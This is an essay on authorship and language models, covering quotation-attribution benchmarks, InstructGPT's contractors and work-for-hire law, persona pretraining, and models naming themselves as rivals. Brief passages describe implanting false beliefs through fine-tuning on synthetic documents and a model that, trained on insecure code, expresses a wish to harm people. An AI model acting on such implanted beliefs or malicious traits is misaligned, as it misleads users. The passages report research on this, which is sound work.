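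The researchers gave 11 models one quotation at a time and asked for the author. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, correctly naming the author of about 25 to 27% of the quotations in the first set and 21 to 23% in the second. At least six of the others scored below 10%. The models rarely declined to answer. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the first set, so it must have named the wrong person for about 60%. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning in almost all the models, and newer models would probably do better.

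The differences between groups remained after matching for fame. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were both about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. For 3,188 quotations, the team counted Google results for the author's name together with the full quotation, and found similar averages in all four groups. This makes it less likely that the gap exists because websites more often print White men's names next to their quotations, but Google's counts are too rough to rule that out.

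### When a model leaves the author out

Most people who paste a quotation into a chatbot want something other than the author's name, so Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the quotation's original context. They call it suppression when a model's reply to such a request doesn't name the author. The prompt contained only the quotation in half of the tests, and in the other half it also listed five quotations with their authors, including the right answer.

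The table gives the percentage of replies that left out the author. When the prompt contained the answer, the figures also include replies that named the wrong person.

| Model | White men, no answer given | Black women, no answer given | White men, answer given | Black women, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8 | 40.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 29.1 | 42.1 | 15.1 | 25.6 |
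| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 26.4 |

When the prompt doesn't include the answer, a model may leave out the name because it hasn't learned it. Differences that remain when the prompt does include the answer are harder to explain. These differences were large for Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B, but small or absent for several stronger models.

The instructions probably contributed to the omissions because they limited every reply to one sentence, and a one-sentence summary of a quotation's context can reasonably leave out its author. When the team added "mentioning the author if relevant" and supplied the answer, all the models named the author almost every time. Suppression therefore seems easy to fix with a better prompt, but users who do not ask for a name will see some authors credited less often than others.

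### Whether the answer key is right

A benchmark built from web quotations could contain the web's errors. If its answer key credited Hall's line to Voltaire, a model would score higher by repeating the mistake than by correctly naming Hall.

Berman and colleagues discarded every quotation that the collection listed under more than one author, then checked 200 of the remaining attributions by hand and found two errors. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,964 quotations in the first set would have the wrong author, too few to change the overall results much. But two errors in 200 are also compatible with an error rate as high as 3.6%, or nearly 290 quotations.

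These checks work less well for the most widely accepted misattributions. Discarding disputed quotations removes a line that appears under both Hall and Voltaire, but keeps one that every website credits to Voltaire. A manual check would catch that error only if the checker traced the line to its first appearance, and the paper does not describe how the team checked the quotations. AttriBench is a good test of whether models know who is usually credited with a quotation, but a weaker test of whether they know who wrote it.

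It also does not report whether the wrong names models gave were more famous than the right ones, so it cannot show whether models tend to misattribute quotations to famous people, as human readers do. Berman and colleagues do suggest that a model without a clear memory of a line may name someone who seems likely to have said it.

### Passages from famous books

Longer passages give a model more evidence of who wrote them, but it can still fail to identify the author. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) divided ten popular books from the free online library Project Gutenberg into 400-word passages and asked three open models who wrote each one. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 72% accuracy.

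Accuracy varied widely by book. In the 2024 version of the study by Adewumi and colleagues, Mixtral named the right author for every sampled passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*, but for only 10% to 29% of the passages from each of three novels by the eighteenth-century writer Tobias Smollett. It seldom declined to name an author. For *Roderick Random*, for example, it gave a wrong name for 141 of 162 passages.

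Smollett's novels had about twice as many downloads as *Great Expectations* that month, so they were not obscure. Accuracy rose with the number of times a book's title appeared on Wikipedia. This suggests that writing about a book helps a model name its author more than the book's popularity does. Ten books are too few to establish this firmly, and all three models are very old. Still, the result fits the distinction between the two kinds of evidence about an author, the texts themselves and the statements about who wrote them. A model could learn to continue Smollett's prose quite well without having seen his name beside it often enough to name him as the author.

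### Missing knowledge or failed recall

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or because it learned the right one but failed to produce it. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes using scientific papers, whose authorship is much better documented than that of most quotations.

The team gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of 9,108 papers from eight disciplines and asked for the authors. They scored each answer with

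error rate = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*)

where *M* is the number of authors the model named correctly, *H* the number of wrong names and *U* the number of real authors it left out. If a paper has four authors and the model names two of them plus a stranger, the error rate is (1 + 2) / (2 + 1 + 2), or 60%.

The average error rate was above 98% for all three models on papers with two or fewer citations. On the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling in citations. The researchers used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data. They confirmed that highly cited papers appear more often in two large public collections of training text.

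Zhong and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions. For each paper, it had to pick the real author list from four options, with the other three taken from papers in the same field. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided. The researchers conclude that most of the errors come from failed recall, not missing knowledge.

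That conclusion may be too strong for the most obscure papers. Titles of papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared in the two training collections, so GPT-4o may have recognised a group of people who work on the subject without remembering the paper. The researchers tried to make such guesses harder. When the wrong lists shared all but one of the real authors, GPT-4o did about as well as before. When they replaced an author with someone who had worked with the first author, its score fell but stayed well above chance. So some of its success probably came from knowing who works with whom, and some from knowing the paper itself.

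Models' internal states also seem to reflect how well known a paper is before they answer. A probe trained on the internal states of two open models at the last token of the question accounted for about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a prediction from the title alone. A model could in principle use this signal to decide when to answer "I don't know". The prompt in this study required a list of names, so the error rates are probably higher than users would see from an assistant that can decline or search the web.

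Tests of quotation attribution should use more than one question format, because a model that answers "Voltaire" to an open question might still pick Hall from a list of four names.

### Training a false credit into a model

Researchers can also implant a false statement in a model and test what the model does with it. They have one model write many documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts, that take the statement for granted, and then fine-tune another model on them.

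*Believe It or Not*, the study that swapped famous experts for invented ones, measured how deeply such statements were implanted by testing whether the model used them when reasoning about related matters, kept to them when challenged, and represented them internally as it represents true statements. Statements implanted through documents often passed these tests. Statements that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile, and their internal representations differed from those of real knowledge.

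By this standard, a model should readily accept the false attribution to Voltaire. He did defend Helvétius, the line fits his views, and hardly anything else a model knows conflicts with it. The belief that Seattle wrote the letter should be weaker, since the letter conflicts with the history of railways. But a model would have to make that connection, as Clark did, and most people who reprinted the letter missed it.

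A misattribution may not need many copies to take hold, since extra copies of a false claim soon do little to strengthen a model's belief in it. Errors that agree with each other, like those in Krestnikov's experiments, are also harder for a model to reject, and the websites that misattribute Hall's line nearly all credit the same man.

### Whether denials correct it

A document that denies a claim usually has to repeat it. An article headed "Voltaire never said it" puts his name next to Hall's line again, and a model trained on the article learns to predict that pairing as well as the denial. If the model learns the pairing better than the denial, the article could strengthen the error.

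How likely this is depends on how well models learn from negated statements. Some of the base models that Laubrock tested misjudged negated statements in a prompt, but this evidence is only suggestive because learning a denial during training is a different task. Models also handle retracted papers poorly, which is another reason for caution.

A bare denial also rules out Voltaire without naming anyone else, so a model asked for a name still associates only his with the line. A correction should work better if it states that Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the sentence in 1906, because the model can then learn a new answer as well as a reason to doubt the old one. The best evidence would come from fine-tuning three copies of one model on different sets of documents and then asking them the same questions. The first set would credit Voltaire, the second would deny that he said it, and the third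 would credit Hall without mentioning him.

### How a model can hold both answers

A model can correctly learn both that people commonly credit the line to Voltaire and that Hall wrote it. Collections of inspiring quotations tend to give only Voltaire's name, while articles about misquotations tend to name Hall. The model's answer then depends on which kind of document the request resembles.

Suppose that 1,000 documents contain the line. Of these, 900 credit Voltaire without comment and 100 explain that Hall wrote it. An idealised predictor that knows only that the line has appeared would name Hall 10% of the time. Now suppose that the word "really" appears near the line in 40% of the explanations but only 2% of the other documents. If a user asks who really said it, the probability of Hall rises to

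(100 × 0.40) / (100 × 0.40 + 900 × 0.02) = 40 / 58 = 69%

The wording of a request can also make Hall less likely. If the word "inspiring" appears near the line in 1% of the explanations and 30% of the other documents, a request for an inspiring quotation reduces the probability of Hall to 1 in 271. These figures are invented, but they show how one model could give two users opposite answers without learning anything in between.

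Post-training makes correct attributions more likely, because it rewards accurate answers. The Voltaire line is among the best-known misquotations, so a current assistant will very likely mention Hall when asked directly who wrote it. The error is more likely to appear when the user asks for something else, such as a speech about free expression, and the model adds the quotation as decoration. AttriBench supports the idea that identifying an author on request and doing so unprompted are separate abilities. GPT-5.1 named the right author more often than Kimi-K2.5 when asked who wrote a quotation (26.7% to 22.5%), but less often when asked only about the quotation's context (13.0% to 16.4%).

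A fair test of what a model believes about a quotation would therefore include a direct question, a question that assumes the wrong author, a multiple-choice question and a writing task where the quotation might come up unprompted. For the Voltaire quotation, the best answer to most of these would say that it usually appears under his name and that Hall wrote it to describe his attitude. For Seattle's speech, a good answer should name at least Smith and Perry and say that nobody knows how much of Smith's version goes back to Seattle.

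## The assistant's hired writers and the law of work made for hire

Language models also write in the first person, as assistants, and they originally learned that voice partly from examples other people wrote. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI paid freelance contractors to write sample replies for an assistant, much as Peter Hannaford drafted columns for Ronald Reagan. In US law, the party that hires a writer can count as the author of the result, which may settle who owns the words but doesn't determine whose voice a model picks up from them.

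### The contractors behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, started as GPT-3, a base model that continued text but often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant. The company hired about 40 contractors, in effect as ghostwriters, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that included writing replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers marked these replies out of 7.

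The training had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote sample replies, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies that models had written. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores a reply by how much the contractors would probably like it.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce replies with higher scores.

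The contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in the first step, so they often wrote both sides of the conversation. Their replies were short, averaging 38 tokens when they answered their own prompts and 88 when they answered customers' prompts. The whole set, including replies kept for validation, comes to about 620,000 tokens, or roughly five novels. The contractors probably wrote less original text than this, because the researchers built several training examples from some of the instructions.

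OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. In the evaluation guidelines, it asked for clear language and no rambling. In borderline cases, contractors had to imagine which reply they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

At least one instruction to the contractors may have affected how the assistant writes. InstructGPT hedged too much. When the researchers asked it what happens if a fast cannonball hits a pumpkin, it began "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen" and then listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. If so, the contractors passed on OpenAI's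 preference through their rankings.

The tastes of individual contractors seem to have mattered less. Any two of them agreed on a ranking about 73% of the time. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had learned mostly what the contractors had in common. But all the contractors had passed the same test and read the same instructions, so some of that common taste may have been OpenAI's. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of InstructGPT, treats the contractors as part of the model's composition and notes that OpenAI's description of how it trained the contractors could equally describe how it trained the model.

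### Models as the new ghostwriters

Models have since taken over much of this work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model revise its own replies according to a list of written principles, and had a model judge which of two replies was less harmful. Four years later, Minder and colleagues post-trained their models on about 300,000 sample conversations in which a Qwen model wrote every reply. That was more than 20 times the number of InstructGPT demonstrations.

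People now put more of their effort into documents that describe the assistant's character, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which post-training then draws out. People also still check samples of what the models write. Companies rarely disclose how many replies paid workers still write or rank, so outsiders can't tell how complete the change is.

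### Two routes to a work made for hire

Under US copyright law, the author of a text is normally the person who wrote it. A work made for hire is an exception. The employer or commissioning party counts as its author and, unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing, owns the copyright from the start. The US Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* gives two routes to this status for works created since 1978:

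- An employee creates the work within the scope of the job.
- Someone specially orders or commissions the work, it belongs to one of nine categories, and both parties sign a written agreement that expressly calls it a work made for hire.

The nine categories are a contribution to a collective work (such as a magazine), part of a film or other audiovisual work, a translation, a supplementary work (such as a foreword), a compilation, an instructional text, a test, answer material for a test, and an atlas.

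The statute does not define "employee". The leading case on the word's meaning is the US Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). CCNV, a charity for homeless people, and the sculptor James Earl Reid both claimed the copyright in a sculpture that showed a homeless family as a modern nativity scene. CCNV had conceived the scene and its title, steered Reid towards reclining figures, and insisted on a shopping cart for the family's belongings. The two sides had never signed an agreement or discussed copyright.

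CCNV argued that it was Reid's employer because it had the right to control the product. The Court rejected this test because anyone who commissions a work can specify what they want, so many commissions would count as employment and the nine categories would have little purpose. The Court instead applied the general law of agency, considering the hiring party's right to control how the work is done and twelve other factors, none of them decisive.

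| Factor | Reid's situation |
|---|---|
| Skill required | Sculpture is a skilled occupation |
| Source of the tools | Reid supplied his own |
| Location of the work | His own studio, in another city |
| Length of the relationship | Less than two months |
| Right to assign more projects | CCNV had none |
| Control over working hours | Reid's, apart from the deadline |
| Method of payment | A fixed sum for one job |
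| Hiring and paying assistants | Reid decided |
| Part of the hiring party's regular business | No |
| Whether the hiring party is in business | CCNV was not |
| Employee benefits | None |
| Tax treatment | CCNV paid no payroll taxes for him |

The Court held that Reid was an independent contractor, so the sculpture was not a work made for hire. It left open whether he and CCNV were joint authors.

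### Why many ghostwriters assign their rights

A company that employs a speechwriter is the legal author of the speeches, but a freelance ghostwriter's position is usually closer to Reid's. With a signed agreement, a freelancer's magazine article can still be a work made for hire as a contribution to a collective work, and a foreword can be one as a supplementary work. A memoir published as a separate book usually fits none of the nine categories, and calling it a work made for hire in the contract does not make it one. To own the copyright, the client therefore needs a signed transfer, called an assignment. Many contracts claim work-for-hire status and add an assignment in case the claim fails.

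A ghostwriter who assigns the copyright remains the legal author and can usually end the transfer after 35 years, but nobody has that right over a work made for hire. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright interests work made for hire by employee* requires the employment or commission to have existed when the writer created the work.

The InstructGPT contractors are harder to classify than Reid. OpenAI found them through outside companies, but it supplied the software they worked in, gave them detailed instructions, and had them work on the task full-time. If they were not employees, their demonstrations might still be works made for hire, as contributions to a collective work, if there was a signed agreement saying so. An assignment would give OpenAI the copyright either way.

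### Moral rights and Alan Clark's diary

British law separates credit from ownership more clearly than US law does. The UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives authors moral rights, including the right to be identified as the author. The Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* describes these rights as personal rather than economic. An author has to assert the right to be identified and can waive it, so a ghostwriter can agree to stay anonymous. US copyright law has comparable rights only for certain works of visual art.

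The Act also gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. Under its section on *False attribution of work* (2022), the false statement can be express or implied, and anyone who issues copies containing it to the public infringes the right. But the right belongs to the person named, who can consent to the attribution. A celebrity who agrees to sign a ghostwritten memoir therefore has no claim under the section, and neither do misled readers.

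Alan Clark, a Conservative politician known for his published diaries, relied on this right in 1998. The London *Evening Standard* had been running a weekly parody, "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with his photograph. The column named its real writer, the journalist Peter Bradshaw, in bold print, but The Independent reported that Mr Justice Lightman still found false attribution and passing off (misleading the public about who is behind a product). The judge found that a substantial number of readers were likely to be confused, and that it was no defence that "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent" readers would not have been. The case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* adds that the deception had to be more than momentary. According to The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name*, the newspaper could continue the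 column if it made clear that Clark was not the author.

The judge considered the whole page, but a training corpus may not preserve all of it. If the software that collected the column kept its title but dropped Bradshaw's byline, a model would learn Bradshaw's jokes under Clark's name.

### Legal authorship and style

Suppose a freelancer ghostwrites a magazine article. The magazine is the legal author if the two sides sign a work-for-hire agreement beforehand. If they sign an assignment instead, the freelancer is the legal author. The words are the same in both cases, so the word counts that Mosteller and Wallace used on the *Federalist* papers would give the same result.

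Courts consider payroll taxes and employee benefits when deciding whether a writer was an employee, but neither affects the prose. A client's control over the details can change the prose a great deal, yet the Supreme Court held that such control does not settle who the author is. Copyright law can therefore explain why a company owns its assistant's sample replies, but we have to examine the language to find out whose habits they contain.

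### "Delve" and the contractors' English

Assistants overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, "delves" was more than 20 times as common as the pre-ChatGPT trend predicted. The researchers used the group of words that had become unexpectedly common to estimate that at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts were written with the help of a language model. The study shows that models have recognisable habits, but not where the habits come from.

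The journalist Alex Hern suggested in a *Guardian* newsletter in April 2024 that language models overuse "delve" because AI companies had hired many workers in African countries, and the word is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The InstructGPT survey gives this idea little support. Among the contractors who gave their nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was Nigerian. But only 19 contractors took part, and OpenAI may have hired different people for later models.

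Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 overused words and found no evidence that the models' design or training data explained the overuse. Their comparisons of models were consistent with human feedback playing a part, although in an online experiment people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they imitated the ranking process and found that participants systematically preferred texts containing certain overused words. The overuse therefore probably reflects the taste of the people who rank replies, but not necessarily their own dialect, since a person may reward a word they never use because it sounds careful or educated.

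Ranking can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In InstructGPT's reward model, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. If contractors choose a reply with "delve" over an otherwise equal one 51% of the time, the difference is ln(51/49), or 0.04. Reinforcement learning then favours higher scores, while a penalty discourages the assistant from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. OpenAI set the strength of this penalty, β, to 0.02. An assistant that reached the ideal balance between the two would multiply the odds of the preferred reply by

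e^(0.04 / 0.02) = e² ≈ 7.4

A model that chose the "delve" version 1% of the time before this training would choose it about 7% of the time afterward. Real training does not reach the balance this calculation assumes, and reward models make errors, so the actual effect could be much smaller. But the calculation shows how a word could become more common in an assistant's replies than in any contractor's own writing.

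### Reactions that carry beliefs

Commissioned text can also change what a model does in situations the text never mentions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with beliefs that matter in cognitive behavioural therapy. They had GPT-4o write brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who felt worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each of the six beliefs had about 343 reactions to the same situations, and at most 1.2% of them contained words that named the belief. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

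Clinicians wrote the test, a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest average probability per token. The main results came from kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as how a person copes with a problem or explains an event. Before training, models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Training on "unlovable" increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

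The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on "capable" ones. When that option was unavailable, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly.

The effect was strongest when the model learned the reactions as its own replies. One Llama model trained this way chose the trained belief 22.0 percentage points more often, compared with 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of a person called Sam and 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Text therefore seems to have more influence when it is worded as the assistant's own speech, but text about other people still has some.

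GPT-4o wrote the replies for all six beliefs, so the models picked up the outlook of the character GPT-4o had been told to portray. A ghostwriter can evidently pass on a client's supposed beliefs without sharing them. Some of GPT-4o's usual manner may also have come through. Training on its emotionally neutral replies raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points in three models, although the reason may simply be that a calm reply resembles one from a secure person.

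Mixing writers with different outlooks probably weakens the effect. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies with ones that reflected another belief, the model's preference for the intended belief fell by 6.2 points more than when they used neutral replacements. Mixing the outlooks of 40 contractors may have weakened the effect in a similar way. But the experiment used only artificial English text, and the effect shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the model was no longer playing the role it had in training.

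### A persona written into pretraining

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, introduced by Minder and colleagues in August 2026, adds commissioned writing much earlier, during pretraining. They gave a Qwen model a constitution and the opening of a document, and had it write a short first-person reflection in the assistant's voice. They inserted these reflections into 51.4 million pretraining documents, about 10% of the total. These included every document that a classifier had rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

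The researchers compared three models with 3 billion parameters and the same post-training. One model's pretraining data included reflections throughout, another's included them only near the end, and the third's included none. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model with none and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections. With 1.7 billion parameters and less training data, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points. Adding reflections late worked at least as well as adding them from the start for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

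The assistant also had to take on the persona in post-training. Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers used ordinary sample conversations instead of ones written in the same persona. But the model retained some of what it had learned in pretraining even when the sample conversations didn't reinforce it. After the researchers removed every sample conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without reflections never cited it.

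In tests at the smaller scale, third-person reflections did little to improve how well a model followed the constitution. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that text has more influence when the model learns it as its own speech. Both experiments measured attitudes and choices, not how many words or phrases the models took from their ghostwriters. They are good evidence that commissioned text can shape a persona's values, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the persona's voice.

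### The persona selection account and its rivals

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects a character the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, a sample reply is evidence of the assistant's character as well as text to imitate. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since both behaviors suggest a malicious character. The same training does not have this broad effect when the user's prompt asks for insecure code, because complying is then consistent with being helpful.

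Assistants also describe themselves in ways that their developers are unlikely to have commissioned. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These remarks make sense if the assistant's character draws on people who appear in the pretraining data. Studies of models' internal states also support this explanation. One found that base models already contain a pattern associated with helpful professionals, which post-trained models use for the assistant.

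Marks and colleagues also compare several views of how far the character accounts for an assistant's behaviour.

| View | What directs the assistant's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Operating system | The character, which the network merely simulates |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism that switches between characters |
| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | The network itself, which has alien goals and uses the character as a mask |
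| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the assistant and may distort the part |
| Author | The story that the assistant appears in, which may take an unwelcome turn |

Post-trained models usually continue text outside a conversation format much as base models do, which is evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view. But in one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would assign Claude either a task it usually prefers or one it usually avoids. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which is hard to reconcile with a network that only simulates each speaker. Marks and colleagues think the evidence is too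 weak to decide between the views.

The choice among the five views matters less for the assistant's voice than for safety. Under any of them, the assistant can write ordinary conversation like a character whose traits came largely from pretraining.

### The company, the contractors or a composite

One could reasonably call the assistant's voice the company's. OpenAI chose the contractors, wrote their instructions and decided when the result was good enough to release, much as Reagan chose his aides and approved their drafts. The hedging in InstructGPT and the reflections written from a constitution both suggest that a company's instructions can influence an assistant's attitudes. But Reagan also wrote hundreds of scripts by hand, so researchers could compare his own prose with his aides', and a company has no prose of its own in that sense. If the assistant's voice is the company's, it is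 only a public voice the company has adopted.

The contractors have the strongest claim to particular habits in the assistant's writing. They wrote the first demonstrations, and their rankings probably made some words more common. Their individual styles are unlikely to have survived recognisably, because training combined the work of dozens of people and rewarded what they agreed on. Most of the assistant's command of language came from the writers in the pretraining data. Training the reinforcement-learning version of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

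The assistant's voice is therefore most likely a composite. Pretraining supplied the language and the characters, the company chose which traits to encourage, and the contractors influenced how the assistant expressed them. The contractors' share has probably shrunk since InstructGPT, as models have taken over writing sample replies. When one model ghostwrites hundreds of thousands of replies, its habits are less likely to average out than those of 40 contractors, and a company that uses another company's model for this work may import that model's habits.

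## Kimi and GLM as Claude: one model's text under another's name

A model can pick up another model's name along with its habits. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which often identified itself as ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer, quoted in Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem*, got that answer in five of eight tries. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* reported that when users asked about DeepSeek's programming interface, V3 gave them instructions for OpenAI's.

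V3 also repeated some of GPT-4's jokes, including the punchlines. Mike Cook, a researcher at King's College London quoted by unwire.pro, thought V3's training data might contain a lot of ChatGPT text. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that ChatGPT text picked up accidentally from the web would be enough to produce such close matches.

A language model learns its name from examples in post-training or gets it from the system prompt, an instruction that the company running the model places before the conversation. Without either, it predicts a name the way it predicts any other word. The name it gives can also depend on the question. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, DeepSeek's assistant referred to itself as ChatGPT while working out whether it was smarter than Gemini, but said no when an editor asked "Are you ChatGPT?"

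### How often models give the wrong name

In August 2026, researchers asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. They asked each question five times per language, which gave 320 answers per model. They used no system prompt and excluded services that secretly added one, because a hidden line naming the model would have determined its answer.

The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. About 60% of the models did so at least once, but that overstates the problem, because a model that gets its name wrong in only 3 answers per 1,000 has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name, so a minority of models must have produced most of the errors.

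The wrong name was usually ChatGPT or Claude. Errors were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Models differed in which wrong names they gave and in which languages.

| Model | Wrong names |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 | Claude in about 95–100% of wrong answers |
| OLMo's assistant versions | Nearly always ChatGPT |
| Perceptron Mk1 | Wrong in 88% of answers, with more than a dozen names |
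| Qwen2.5 models | Common in Korean, Russian and Spanish, none in Chinese |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only in Chinese |

Kimi is a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen is Alibaba's.

Developers can reduce these errors quickly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used one model to question 16 others about their identity, hiding the question in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks and following up when the answer was vague. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. The rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the newer versions had more training on their own identity, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model's giving its correct name is little evidence of whose text it learned from.

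### Three possible causes

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If some of those outputs give the teacher's name, the student can learn to use that name for itself. But answers to coding requests seldom include the teacher's name, and a developer can replace "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data before training. A distilled model may therefore never give its teacher's name.

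Ordinary web text could also be the cause, even if nobody at the company queried a rival's model. People have posted millions of chatbot conversations online, and a model pretrained on them learns which names usually follow "I am".

Third, the model may have learned to behave like an assistant without learning which one. On the persona selection account, post-training picks out a character the model already knows, and the best-known assistant is an obvious candidate. In a comment on *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, a reader says that some models trained on text from before 2022 called themselves Siri or Alexa. The assistant's name might not have to appear in post-training, since the model in *Weird Generalization* took on Hitler's persona from details that never named him.

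| Cause | Expected wrong name | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's, fairly consistently | The teacher's phrasing and habits |
| Web text | Whichever name is common in that language and period | Similar errors in models trained on similar text |
| A generic assistant | The most famous assistant, or a mixture | A readiness to accept suggested names |

The web explanation accounts most easily for the differences between languages. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the English self-introductions in a corpus give the developer's own model name but only 5% of the Chinese ones do, and that post-training multiplies the odds of the correct name by 1,000 in both languages. The model will then give a wrong name in about 0.15% of English answers and 1.9% of Chinese ones. The gap would be even wider if most of the identity training were in English.

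Distillation fits the Kimi K2 models best, because they gave one wrong name so consistently. Users had noticed the same thing when K2.5 came out in January 2026, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Web text could also produce a consistent name, but other models trained on similar text should then give that name too. When the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while comparison models from Qwen and OpenAI never did in 48 answers each. Most of K3's wrong answers came from one wording of the question.

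Greenblatt also wrote the start of a reply and let K3 finish it. K3 filled in the dated version codes that programmers use to request a particular Claude model. Claude models do not give these codes when they describe themselves, which suggests that K3 had trained on records of requests to Claude. However, the codes also appear in public software and documentation, so K3 could have learned them there.

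In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. The outputs of these models differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination, not copying. The difference is good evidence that the models aren't relabelled copies, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained only partly on another model's outputs can still write quite differently.

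### Claude as Qwen and DeepSeek

Claude makes the same kind of mistake. When someone asked Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese which company had developed it, it replied that it was Qwen, from Alibaba. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one question in Chinese, and in answer to another it said that DeepSeek had developed it.

*Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* concludes that it probably did not. One user suspected that a reseller was passing off Qwen as Claude, but the model also called itself Qwen on Anthropic's official service. Another user got the correct name by asking in English. The article argues that distillation would have caused a more consistent error. This isn't decisive, because a model distilled only on Chinese text might also make the mistake only in Chinese. But Sonnet gave two different names, which web text would explain and distillation from a single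 model would not.

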